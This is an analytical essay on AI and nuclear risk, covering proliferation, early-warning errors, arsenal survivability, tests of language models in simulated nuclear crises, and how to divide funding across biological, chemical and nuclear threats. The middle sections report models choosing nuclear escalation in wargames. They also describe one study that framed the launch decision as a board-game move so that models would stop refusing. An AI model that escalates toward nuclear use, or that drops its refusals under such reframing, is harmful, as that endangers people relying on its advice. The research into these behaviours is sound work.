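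If AI made cheap, hidden enrichment practical, it could add more to the risk from states through nuclear proliferation than through biological weapons, even while biology remained the greater danger from small groups. Many governments already have the laboratories and trained staff to make biological weapons, and refrain mostly as a matter of policy. Cheap, hidden enrichment, by contrast, would give a nuclear option to countries that have never had one. Nuclear weapons are also much more useful for deterring a specific enemy than a disease that could spread back to the country that used it.

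## Proliferation compared with AI-driven nuclear instability

Some analysts think AI's main nuclear danger lies in the roughly 12,000 existing warheads rather than in new arsenals. AI could make leaders more likely to use these weapons without helping anyone obtain fissile material.

One reason for this view is that existing nuclear powers hold most of the data AI would need for weapon design. In a background paper for the February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, therefore judged AI unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread. His argument doesn't address enrichment or concealment, which other analysts expect AI to help with.

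The largest arsenals have also lost their legal limits. New START, the treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), which also mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks and proliferation, but they set no timetable and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from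 unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Errors in warning and advice

An early-warning system uses satellite and radar signals to detect incoming missiles. Officers report the result to a leader, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. In 1983 a Soviet system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. His technicians could not find the missiles on radar, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense (World Economic Forum, 2018).

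Some invented figures show why a single alarm deserves doubt. Suppose the chance that a real attack is under way is one in a million. The satellites always detect a real attack, but they also give a false alarm one time in 10,000. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If an independent radar with the same error rate also shows missiles, the chance rises to 99%. AI that combines both signals may be more accurate than either alone. But if it makes a mistake, the leader may see one confident assessment instead of two reports that disagree.

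Leaders under stress may also trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Kimball (2026) adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI could give commanders a list of military responses that leaves out more creative solutions. Long is less worried about false alarms, because American warning systems are already highly automated and AI would probably add only modestly to the risk. That is plausible as long as officers question AI assessments as readily as Petrov questioned the warning on his screen.

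### Less time to decide

The time a leader has to think is roughly:

time to decide = warning time - time to confirm the attack - time to send the order

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide missiles, which AI helps guide, can manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They could cut the window to under 10 minutes because they get closer before anyone detects them.

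AI in the warning system could give some of that time back. In an invented example, a country has 25 minutes of warning and needs 8 to confirm an attack and 5 to send an order, which leaves its leader 12 minutes to think. If a boost-glide missile cuts the warning to 12 minutes, the leader has no time to think. AI that confirmed the attack in 2 minutes instead of 8 would give the leader 5 minutes.

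Faster analysis loses this benefit if governments use it to act sooner. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable worried about this because delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and officers time to talk. AI Frontiers points out that during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

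### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. AI could help an attacker find these missiles by searching far more images and sensor recordings than human analysts can. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack has a reason to fire them first.

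If an attacker has the same chance, p, of finding and destroying each of n launchers, then:

chance that at least one survives = 1 - pⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% |

Better tracking therefore threatens small arsenals long before it threatens large ones. But the formula treats each launcher separately, and a breakthrough in finding submarines might expose a whole fleet at once.

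The 2026 war with Iran suggests that hunting mobile launchers remains hard. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, using AI to help track and select them. But AI Frontiers describes Iran trying to fire hidden missiles before American drones found them, during a fight that lasted months. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation if it missed even a few launchers.

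But leaders who fear that their weapons are vulnerable may act without proof. A RAND specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum thought AI could give people "itchier trigger fingers" if they believed that hesitating meant losing. Fear could also drive an arms race. According to AI Frontiers, China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700. If Chinese leaders doubted that enough of those warheads would survive an attack, they would have reason to build more, and no treaty now limits the American response.

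Conventional attacks could cause similar fears. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball also writes that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they play leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

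At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two came from random accidents that Payne built into the game to represent technical failures and miscommunication. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

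AI Frontiers describes this result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is misleading because 95% is the share of games with nuclear use, not the share of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, with both sides choosing an action on each, for a total of about 31 decisions. If each decision had even a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it (1 - 0.98³¹). The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

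*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed side in a contest, where a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. In English, five of the nine models launched in at least 79% of runs even when their side was already winning, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

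The language of the model's reasoning also changed the result. With the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims than English text does, but could not inspect the models' training data to check.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far. It has 151 scenarios, with real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

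Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of these responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of responses in which a model chose either a threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across models, this share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias.

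The benchmark also included questions about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. As advisers, these models seem more likely to worsen a crisis than to persuade a government to build a bomb. The result does not show how much they would help an engineer whose government had already decided to build one.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

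| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a superpower over many turns | Tactical use in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose one final move, with no risk of retaliation | 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a real country | Under 2% of responses |

The rules and wording of a simulation evidently affect the outcome so much that none of these figures can be used to estimate what a model would advise in a real crisis. They are even weaker evidence about what a government would do, since a leader would also hear from human advisers. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used in the studies.

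A model's advice on escalation can be unreliable. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

### Where governments might use AI

The danger also depends on which parts of the nuclear system use AI. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations discussed eight uses of AI in nuclear forces and their command systems (NC3). They saw more risk in using AI to advise on launches than in using it for weapons research.

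Long shows how a government could gradually adopt the riskier uses. An American president has a printed handbook of nuclear options. Officials could put it on a tablet, link it to databases, have software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have the software recommend a response. Each change might look reasonable but would probably add risk. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include requiring new testing and approval before a support tool is used for a more sensitive task.

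An older NTI paper, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, instead calls decision-support tools relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as decision support, since finding a document faster is much safer than recommending a strike. The paper does reject AI that would automatically launch a retaliatory strike.

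### Human control and its limits

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

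These pledges rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they do not stop AI from shaping the information a leader sees. Kimball points out that governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another accountable. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, under which leaders should know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to ignore them.

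AI Frontiers argues that humans remain the likely cause of a nuclear war because no leader would hand such an important decision to AI. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk.

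The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. It built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once switched on, would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by Soviet leaders. Long suggests that AI could appeal for the same reason to a ruler who fears a surprise attack but doesn't trust the generals or a successor.

Still, AI Frontiers is probably right that a human would make the decision in most countries. This is only partly reassuring, because AI Frontiers also argues that AI makes war more likely by fuelling arms races, misleading leaders and giving them less time to respond.

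AI could also help stabilize a crisis. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) writes that using AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. AI could also reroute messages after an attack damages communications. Leaders who are confident that an order to retaliate would still get through have less reason to launch early.

### Comparing the two dangers

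| | AI helps create new nuclear states | AI makes existing nuclear states less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A state must decide to build weapons and then succeed. No public case shows that AI has helped. | The weapons exist and militaries are adopting AI. Nobody has measured its effect on the chance of war. |
| Scale | Probably a few weapons at first | Anything from one weapon to thousands |
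| Reversibility | States rarely give up a finished arsenal | Governments can remove risky software, but not a rival's ability to track their forces |
| Who can act | Inspectors, suppliers, intelligence agencies, allies and AI companies | Mainly the nine governments that control the weapons |

The following example uses invented figures for AI's effects to illustrate how the two dangers could develop over time. In the survey described earlier, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.25% a year. If AI raised that yearly chance by a tenth, it would add at least 2,500 expected deaths a year.

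Suppose AI also leads to one extra nuclear state every 40 years, and each such state has a 0.1% chance a year of using ten weapons and killing 2.7 million people. After 20 years there would be half an extra state on average, adding 1,350 expected deaths a year. The harm from proliferation would equal the harm from instability after about 37 years, or in under four if new states were ten times as likely to use their weapons.

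On these assumptions, instability matters more at first, but the danger from proliferation grows as new arsenals accumulate. The claim that AI's main nuclear danger comes from existing arsenals is therefore more convincing for the next few years than for the next few decades. That claim also assumes that AI makes war more likely overall, which is uncertain because AI could make warning systems either more or less reliable.

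### How new nuclear states add to instability

Each new nuclear state also adds pairs of nuclear states that could come into conflict. Nine states form 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2), and a tenth would bring the total to 45. Most pairs have no serious quarrel, but a state that builds the bomb usually has a particular enemy in mind, and that enemy may already have nuclear weapons or decide to get them.

A new arsenal would also be small and therefore easier to destroy in a first strike, like the ten-launcher force in the earlier example. Its leaders would have more reason than those of an established nuclear power to launch on an uncertain warning or to automate retaliation. They would probably also have fewer satellites and radars to check whether the warning was real.

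## Dividing safety and policy effort among the three

The harm that another dollar or hour of work would prevent depends on the size of each risk, what people have already done about it, and how much the remaining measures cost. A government could believe that AI adds most to biological risk and still do more good by spending its next grant on nuclear security.

### The value of extra effort

The rule for comparing two uses of effort is:

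value of extra effort = expected harm × fraction of it removed per unit of effort

In this example with invented figures, AI adds 1,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks and 100 through nuclear ones. Each measure in the table costs $10 million.

| Measure | Expected deaths a year from this risk | Share removed | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing of AI models for biological risk | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
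| Repairing known software flaws at nuclear sites | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| More nuclear inspectors, once the flaws are repaired | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |

The next $10 million should go to the nuclear repairs. Nuclear risk is only a tenth of biological risk, but the repairs remove 20 times as large a share of it as the same money would remove of biological risk, so they prevent more deaths. After that, the money should go back to biology, because the best remaining nuclear measure prevents fewer than one death a year. Splitting the $10 million in proportion to the two risks would prevent only about 5.5 deaths, assuming that a partly funded measure does a proportional amount of good.

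Nobody has reliable figures for either term of the rule, and a simple risk score is a poor substitute. The Federation of American Scientists analyses AI dangers with a common formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such scores can't be used to allocate defensive resources optimally, partly because the formula ignores correlations between its terms.

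This matters for AI because the people most able to make a weapon may be the least willing to use it. Suppose half of potential attackers are trained and have a 10% chance of success, but only 0.1% of them are willing to attack. The other half are untrained and have a 0.1% chance of success, and 10% of them are willing. In both groups, the chance that a person is willing and would succeed is 0.01%. Multiplying the average chance of success by the average willingness (5.05% × 5.05%) gives about 0.26%, which is about 25 times too high.

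The averages also understate how much AI would increase the risk. If AI raised the untrained group's chance of success to 1%, the true risk would rise more than fivefold, to 0.055%, while the figure based on averages would rise only from 0.26% to 0.28%. An official who relied on the averages would see little reason to pay for safeguards aimed at beginners.

Cox also objects that attackers adapt. He recommends models in which the defender predicts how an attacker would respond to each defence before choosing which defences to use. If better DNA screening stops a group from carrying out a biological attack with 1,000 expected deaths, and the group turns to a chemical attack with 50, the screening has saved a net 950 lives. Aum Shinrikyo switched to chemical weapons after its biological weapons failed. Displacement is a smaller problem when attackers move to weapons with a lower maximum death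 toll, which is another argument for blocking contagious agents first.

Some measures reduce several risks at once. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, helps against all three kinds of weapon, so its value is the sum of what it prevents in each field. In *Improving Risk-Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, Cox (2009) warns about scoring systems that leave out such interdependencies.

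### Matching measures to barriers

A measure helps most when it strengthens a barrier that still holds attackers back or replaces one that AI is weakening. The table lists the main measures by barrier and shows which ones an AI company can take and which require a government.

| Weapon | What stands in the way of harm | Measure | What an AI company can do | What only governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
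| Biological | Lack of skill | Model safeguards | Test models, refuse requests, watch for misuse | Make testing compulsory |
| Biological | Turning a digital design into DNA | Synthesis screening | Help build better screening software | Make screening compulsory |
| Biological | Early discovery of an outbreak | Surveillance | Supply models and money | Run public health systems and act on warnings |
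| Biological | Immunity and treatment | Countermeasures | Help design vaccines and drugs | Approve them and organise their distribution |
| Chemical | Getting ingredients | Precursor control | Refuse to help buyers evade controls | License and restrict sales |
| Chemical | Discovery of production | Monitoring of plants and purchases | Help analyse trade data | Inspect plants |
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Material security | Very little | Set and enforce rules for guards and accounting |
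| Nuclear | Discovery of a secret programme | Inspection | Supply tools for analysing images and records | Grant inspectors access and punish violations |
| Nuclear | Protection of secrets and control systems | Cyber defence of facilities | Find flaws and give defenders early access to models | Protect classified networks and set standards |
| Nuclear | Caution in a crisis | NC3 rules | Test models for escalation and limit their use | Decide how to use AI in their own forces |

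AI companies have the most influence over biological risk, where lack of skill is a large part of the barrier and their products could supply that skill. They can stop a model from guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure, but they can't guard a plutonium store. A company should therefore probably spend a larger share of its effort on biology than a government does, even if the two agree about the size of each risk.

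Model safeguards can't protect against a downloaded open-weight model, so biological defence also needs measures that work whatever tool the attacker used. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation writes that the foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These measures also protect people from natural outbreaks, so they would be useful even if AI turned out to give attackers little help.

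A measure can be more useful if it is faster, as with disease surveillance. The nonprofit SecureBio looks for dangerous organisms by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes a year-long effort, with funding from the OpenAI Foundation, to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result to three days. If cases double every three days, getting a result six days sooner means detecting the outbreak at a quarter of the size.

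An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) describes the rapid decline of US public health infrastructure and expertise as perhaps the most immediate biological concern. Rehiring US public health staff might therefore reduce risk more per dollar than developing a better detection model.

AI companies can also give defenders access to their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives selected organisations access to its life-science model. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, not just by its resemblance to known threats. This addresses the weakness that Microsoft's researchers found in screening software, but the programme can't require DNA suppliers to use the new software. Only a legislature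 or regulator can make screening compulsory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a June 2026 open letter supporting compulsory screening, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites the letter.

In chemistry, the most useful measures depend less on AI companies. Bajema and Zarka recommend building systems that spot suspicious patterns in purchases, which would help against both chemical and nuclear programmes. Someone still has to investigate each alert, so a country with the software but no investigators would gain little from it.

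### Where the money goes

Governments, foundations and AI companies have recently announced far more funding for biological risk than for nuclear risk. The largest announcement that specifically concerns AI is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £300 million in support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is providing £100 million in cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in computing credits, model access and technical help. The lab will start by looking for new biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The government has not said when the lab will start or how many years the funding will cover.

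Private money for nuclear work is much scarcer. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, lists 20 recipients in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). A group of funders that includes Carnegie gave $5.44 million to 12 projects at the same time, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Eight grants worth about $3 million count towards both totals, so the two announcements together come to about $10.7 million.

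| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million in cash, up to £200 million in kind | Using AI against biological threats |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | Over $130 million | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| Carnegie and the nuclear consortium | About $10.7 million | Nuclear dangers of all kinds |

Zaremba described the OpenAI Foundation's grants before they were final, and he does not say how much will go to biology. Nuclear risk is not one of the programme's four areas, though its cybersecurity work might protect some nuclear facilities. One per cent of the $130 million would fund about three grants the size of Carnegie's average nuclear grant.

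Little of the nuclear money goes to AI and proliferation. Only one of Carnegie's 20 grants is mainly about AI policy. It gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to bring nuclear and AI specialists together. Most of the consortium's 12 projects concern escalation, crisis communication or weapons in space. None has a title about AI helping a new state build a bomb.

Organisations that work on both nuclear and biological threats may still receive AI money for only one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative works on both, and Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* reports that OpenAI gave it a grant to improve the sharing of information about AI-related biological risks. The grant was probably small, since 14 organisations shared $1 million in cash.

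Philanthropic funding for nuclear work has also been unstable. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question based on a public database of grants, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, then one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. The charity adviser Founders Pledge roughly estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a shortfall of more than $7 million. These figures are too old to describe the field today, but they show how much one foundation's decision can affect it.

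The IAEA's safeguards budget is more than 80 times that of the four-person unit that serves the biological convention. But governments also spend heavily on public health. The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund that helps countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February. Britain is investing £1 billion in laboratories and other centres, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Both programmes also cover natural outbreaks, so counting all their money as defence against weapons would overstate spending on that defence.

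Nuclear-armed states spend far more on weapons than anyone spends on reducing the danger. AFP's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the nine states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. That is about 11,000 times the combined total of the two nuclear grant announcements. Some of the spending may reduce risk, for example by making warheads safer, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

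AI companies do not publish staff numbers for each kind of weapon, so their tests are the best available guide to how they divide their effort. Most published tests concern biology, though Amazon's experiment covered all four domains about equally.

The case for more funding depends on what the next grant would achieve, so none of this proves that biology has too much money. The nuclear consortium funded 12 of the nearly 500 applications it received, so many projects still need money, though outsiders can't tell how many of them are good. Founders Pledge made a similar point about the MacArthur shortfall, arguing that if the foundation's departure had endangered no important project, donors could have spent the $7 million better elsewhere.

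### Four ways to divide the effort

Many funders want AI safety work on weapons to concentrate on biology. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and improving the response to them, partly because AI could lower the barriers for attackers. There is a strong case for AI companies to concentrate on biology, because their safeguards directly limit how much models can help attackers who lack skill. The case is weaker for governments, which control most of the measures against nuclear proliferation and can't expect anyone else to carry them out.

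Bajema and Zarka favour a more balanced division of effort. They call for "analytical balance" and ask whether policymakers can be sure they are "allocating limited resources effectively" when so much attention goes to biology, but they do not propose a split of money or staff. Of their eight recommendations, two are about nuclear weapons (rules for AI in nuclear systems, and stronger nuclear safeguards and export controls) and one is about public health. The other five, such as training diplomats and regularly testing many AI models, apply to all three kinds of weapon. None is only about chemical weapons, which suggests that a risk ranked in the middle is easily overlooked.

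Spreading effort across the three fields makes sense when the ranking is uncertain and each field has a few good, inexpensive measures. It makes less sense as a permanent rule, because equal attention would eventually mean paying for weak nuclear or chemical measures while better biological ones went unfunded.

A third approach is to put most effort into biology and keep cheap nuclear measures as insurance. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is an example. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI adds 10 expected nuclear deaths a year and a 5% chance that analysts are badly wrong and it adds 1,000. The average is then:

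0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 deaths a year

A $2 million measure that removed 5% of this risk would prevent about three deaths a year, or 1.5 per million dollars. The biological testing in the earlier example prevents only 0.5 per million dollars.

But nearly all of that benefit comes from the unlikely, severe case, so the measure has to work in that case. The severe case probably involves a capable state with its own computers, which a commercial chatbot's refusals would not stop. If the measure removed 5% of the risk in the mild case but only 0.1% in the severe one, it would prevent about 0.26 deaths per million dollars, fewer than the biological testing would. Inspections and material security are better insurance than a chatbot filter because they work whether or not the state uses a company's model.

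Other analysts would put the nuclear effort into preventing war between countries that already have the weapons. Recent philanthropy leans this way. The main measures are rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which cost little to write but take a great deal of diplomacy to agree on. AI Frontiers doubts that AI in nuclear decisions is neglected, noting that it has come up at the United Nations and at US-China summits. It also points to billions of dollars for research on existential risks from AI, but that figure covers a much broader field, and discussion at summits doesn't mean that governments have adopted rules for testing the systems they buy.

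These positions are partly compatible because they suit different organisations. An AI company can concentrate on biology and still pay for a few nuclear checks. A nuclear-armed government can't leave its own launch procedures to anyone else, and a foundation can look for work that both have neglected.

### The Asilomar principles and the biodefence commission

The April 2026 conference at Asilomar in California tried to cover biological and nuclear risks with one set of principles. Its five organisers adopted them after the discussions, so they are not a text that all the participants signed. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, set out seven:

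1. AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must support nonproliferation and stability between states.
4. AI developers must help anticipate risks, including by assessing new capabilities before release.
5. AI used for monitoring and verification must be explainable, accountable and secure.
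6. Governance must include all countries and share AI's benefits.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

Some of the principles require more than their headings suggest. Under the second, governments should introduce only new NC3 systems that have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Nobody has yet measured AI's effect on that risk, so a strict reading would block most new uses of AI in NC3. The fifth principle includes protecting the models that inspectors use, because a proliferator with a copy of one could practise evading it. The sixth combines limits on dangerous technology with efforts to reduce countries' reasons for wanting weapons. Those efforts matter most for latent states, whose restraint depends more on motive than on ability.

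The principles do not rank the two risks or specify how to divide money between them, and they do not cover chemical weapons. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. This could be a cheap way to improve the allocation, since companies often see a new ability first but may not recognise its use in a weapons programme. The forum would not be much use on nuclear weapon design without members who hold security clearances.

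The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US group based at the Atlantic Council think tank, makes more specific proposals. After a public meeting in June 2026, it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its national biodefence plan. It wants investment in:

- surveillance and forecasting that combine data on people, animals, plants and the environment;
- diagnostics and the search for treatments and vaccines;
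- forensic tools for tracing an agent and telling natural sequences from AI-designed ones;
- digital watermarks that show which AI tool designed a sequence;
- secure facilities for testing general-purpose, open-weight and specialised biological models before release;
- screening that covers DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and desktop DNA printers.

The Commission points out that no federal rule yet requires developers to check a model for biological risk before releasing it. It also wants the government to give AI companies more information about threats, and companies to give agencies access to advanced models. These proposals address several barriers at once, so a failure in one safeguard would not leave the country undefended. But the Commission did not estimate what they would cost or how much risk each would remove. Because it exists to promote biodefence, its support for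 more biological spending is weak evidence that nuclear work deserves less.

### Signs that should change the allocation

Funders should revise the split as evidence arrives. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend matching each response to the urgency and consequences of the risk, and reassessing priorities regularly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing and capability limits before release. Their study excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The table lists some observable signs and a reasonable response to each.

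| Sign | Where effort should move |
|---|---|
| A controlled trial finds that AI materially helps trained chemists or nuclear engineers | Testing and safeguards for that weapon |
| Novices with current models complete far more laboratory work than those without | Biological safeguards and DNA screening |
| A repeat of that trial with a larger group again finds little benefit | Away from novices, towards trained teams |
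| A country or company enriches uranium in a much smaller or less power-hungry plant | Nuclear detection and export controls |
| Inspectors or intelligence agencies find AI at the centre of a secret weapons programme | Measures aimed at states, including open-weight models |
| An AI-assisted intruder reaches a nuclear site's control or security systems | Cyber defence of facilities |
| Attackers use a new AI-designed poison that is on no control list | Chemical monitoring based on effects, not names |
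| A government lets AI recommend nuclear launches | NC3 rules and crisis communication |
| A country makes DNA screening compulsory and enforces it | The next best measure, in any field |

The last sign is good news, but funders could easily miss its importance. Once a cheap measure is in place, its field may warrant less new funding, even if that field's remaining risk is still the largest of the three.

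A rise in risk does not always justify moving money either. In the example at the start of this section, more nuclear inspectors would prevent 0.9 deaths a year once the software repairs were finished. If the remaining nuclear risk doubled, they would prevent 1.8, still fewer than the 5 that biological testing would prevent. Money should move to nuclear work only if that risk grew more than fivefold or someone found a better way to reduce it.

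Better tests would make some of these signs easier to interpret. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a project on how well AI benchmark scores track real laboratory abilities. If the scores track them closely, companies could rely more on cheap written tests. Otherwise, funders should pay for more laboratory trials, which are slower and more expensive.

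Bajema and Zarka suggest watching for new, well-organised datasets. The theft or assembly of a large dataset on warheads or weaponised pathogens could matter more than the release of a slightly stronger model. They also expect that robots that can do skilled physical work would let AI help with more stages of a weapons programme.

Many countries are poorly prepared to notice such signs. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Better reporting could stop governments and foundations from spending for years on the wrong risk, though it would not reduce any risk directly.
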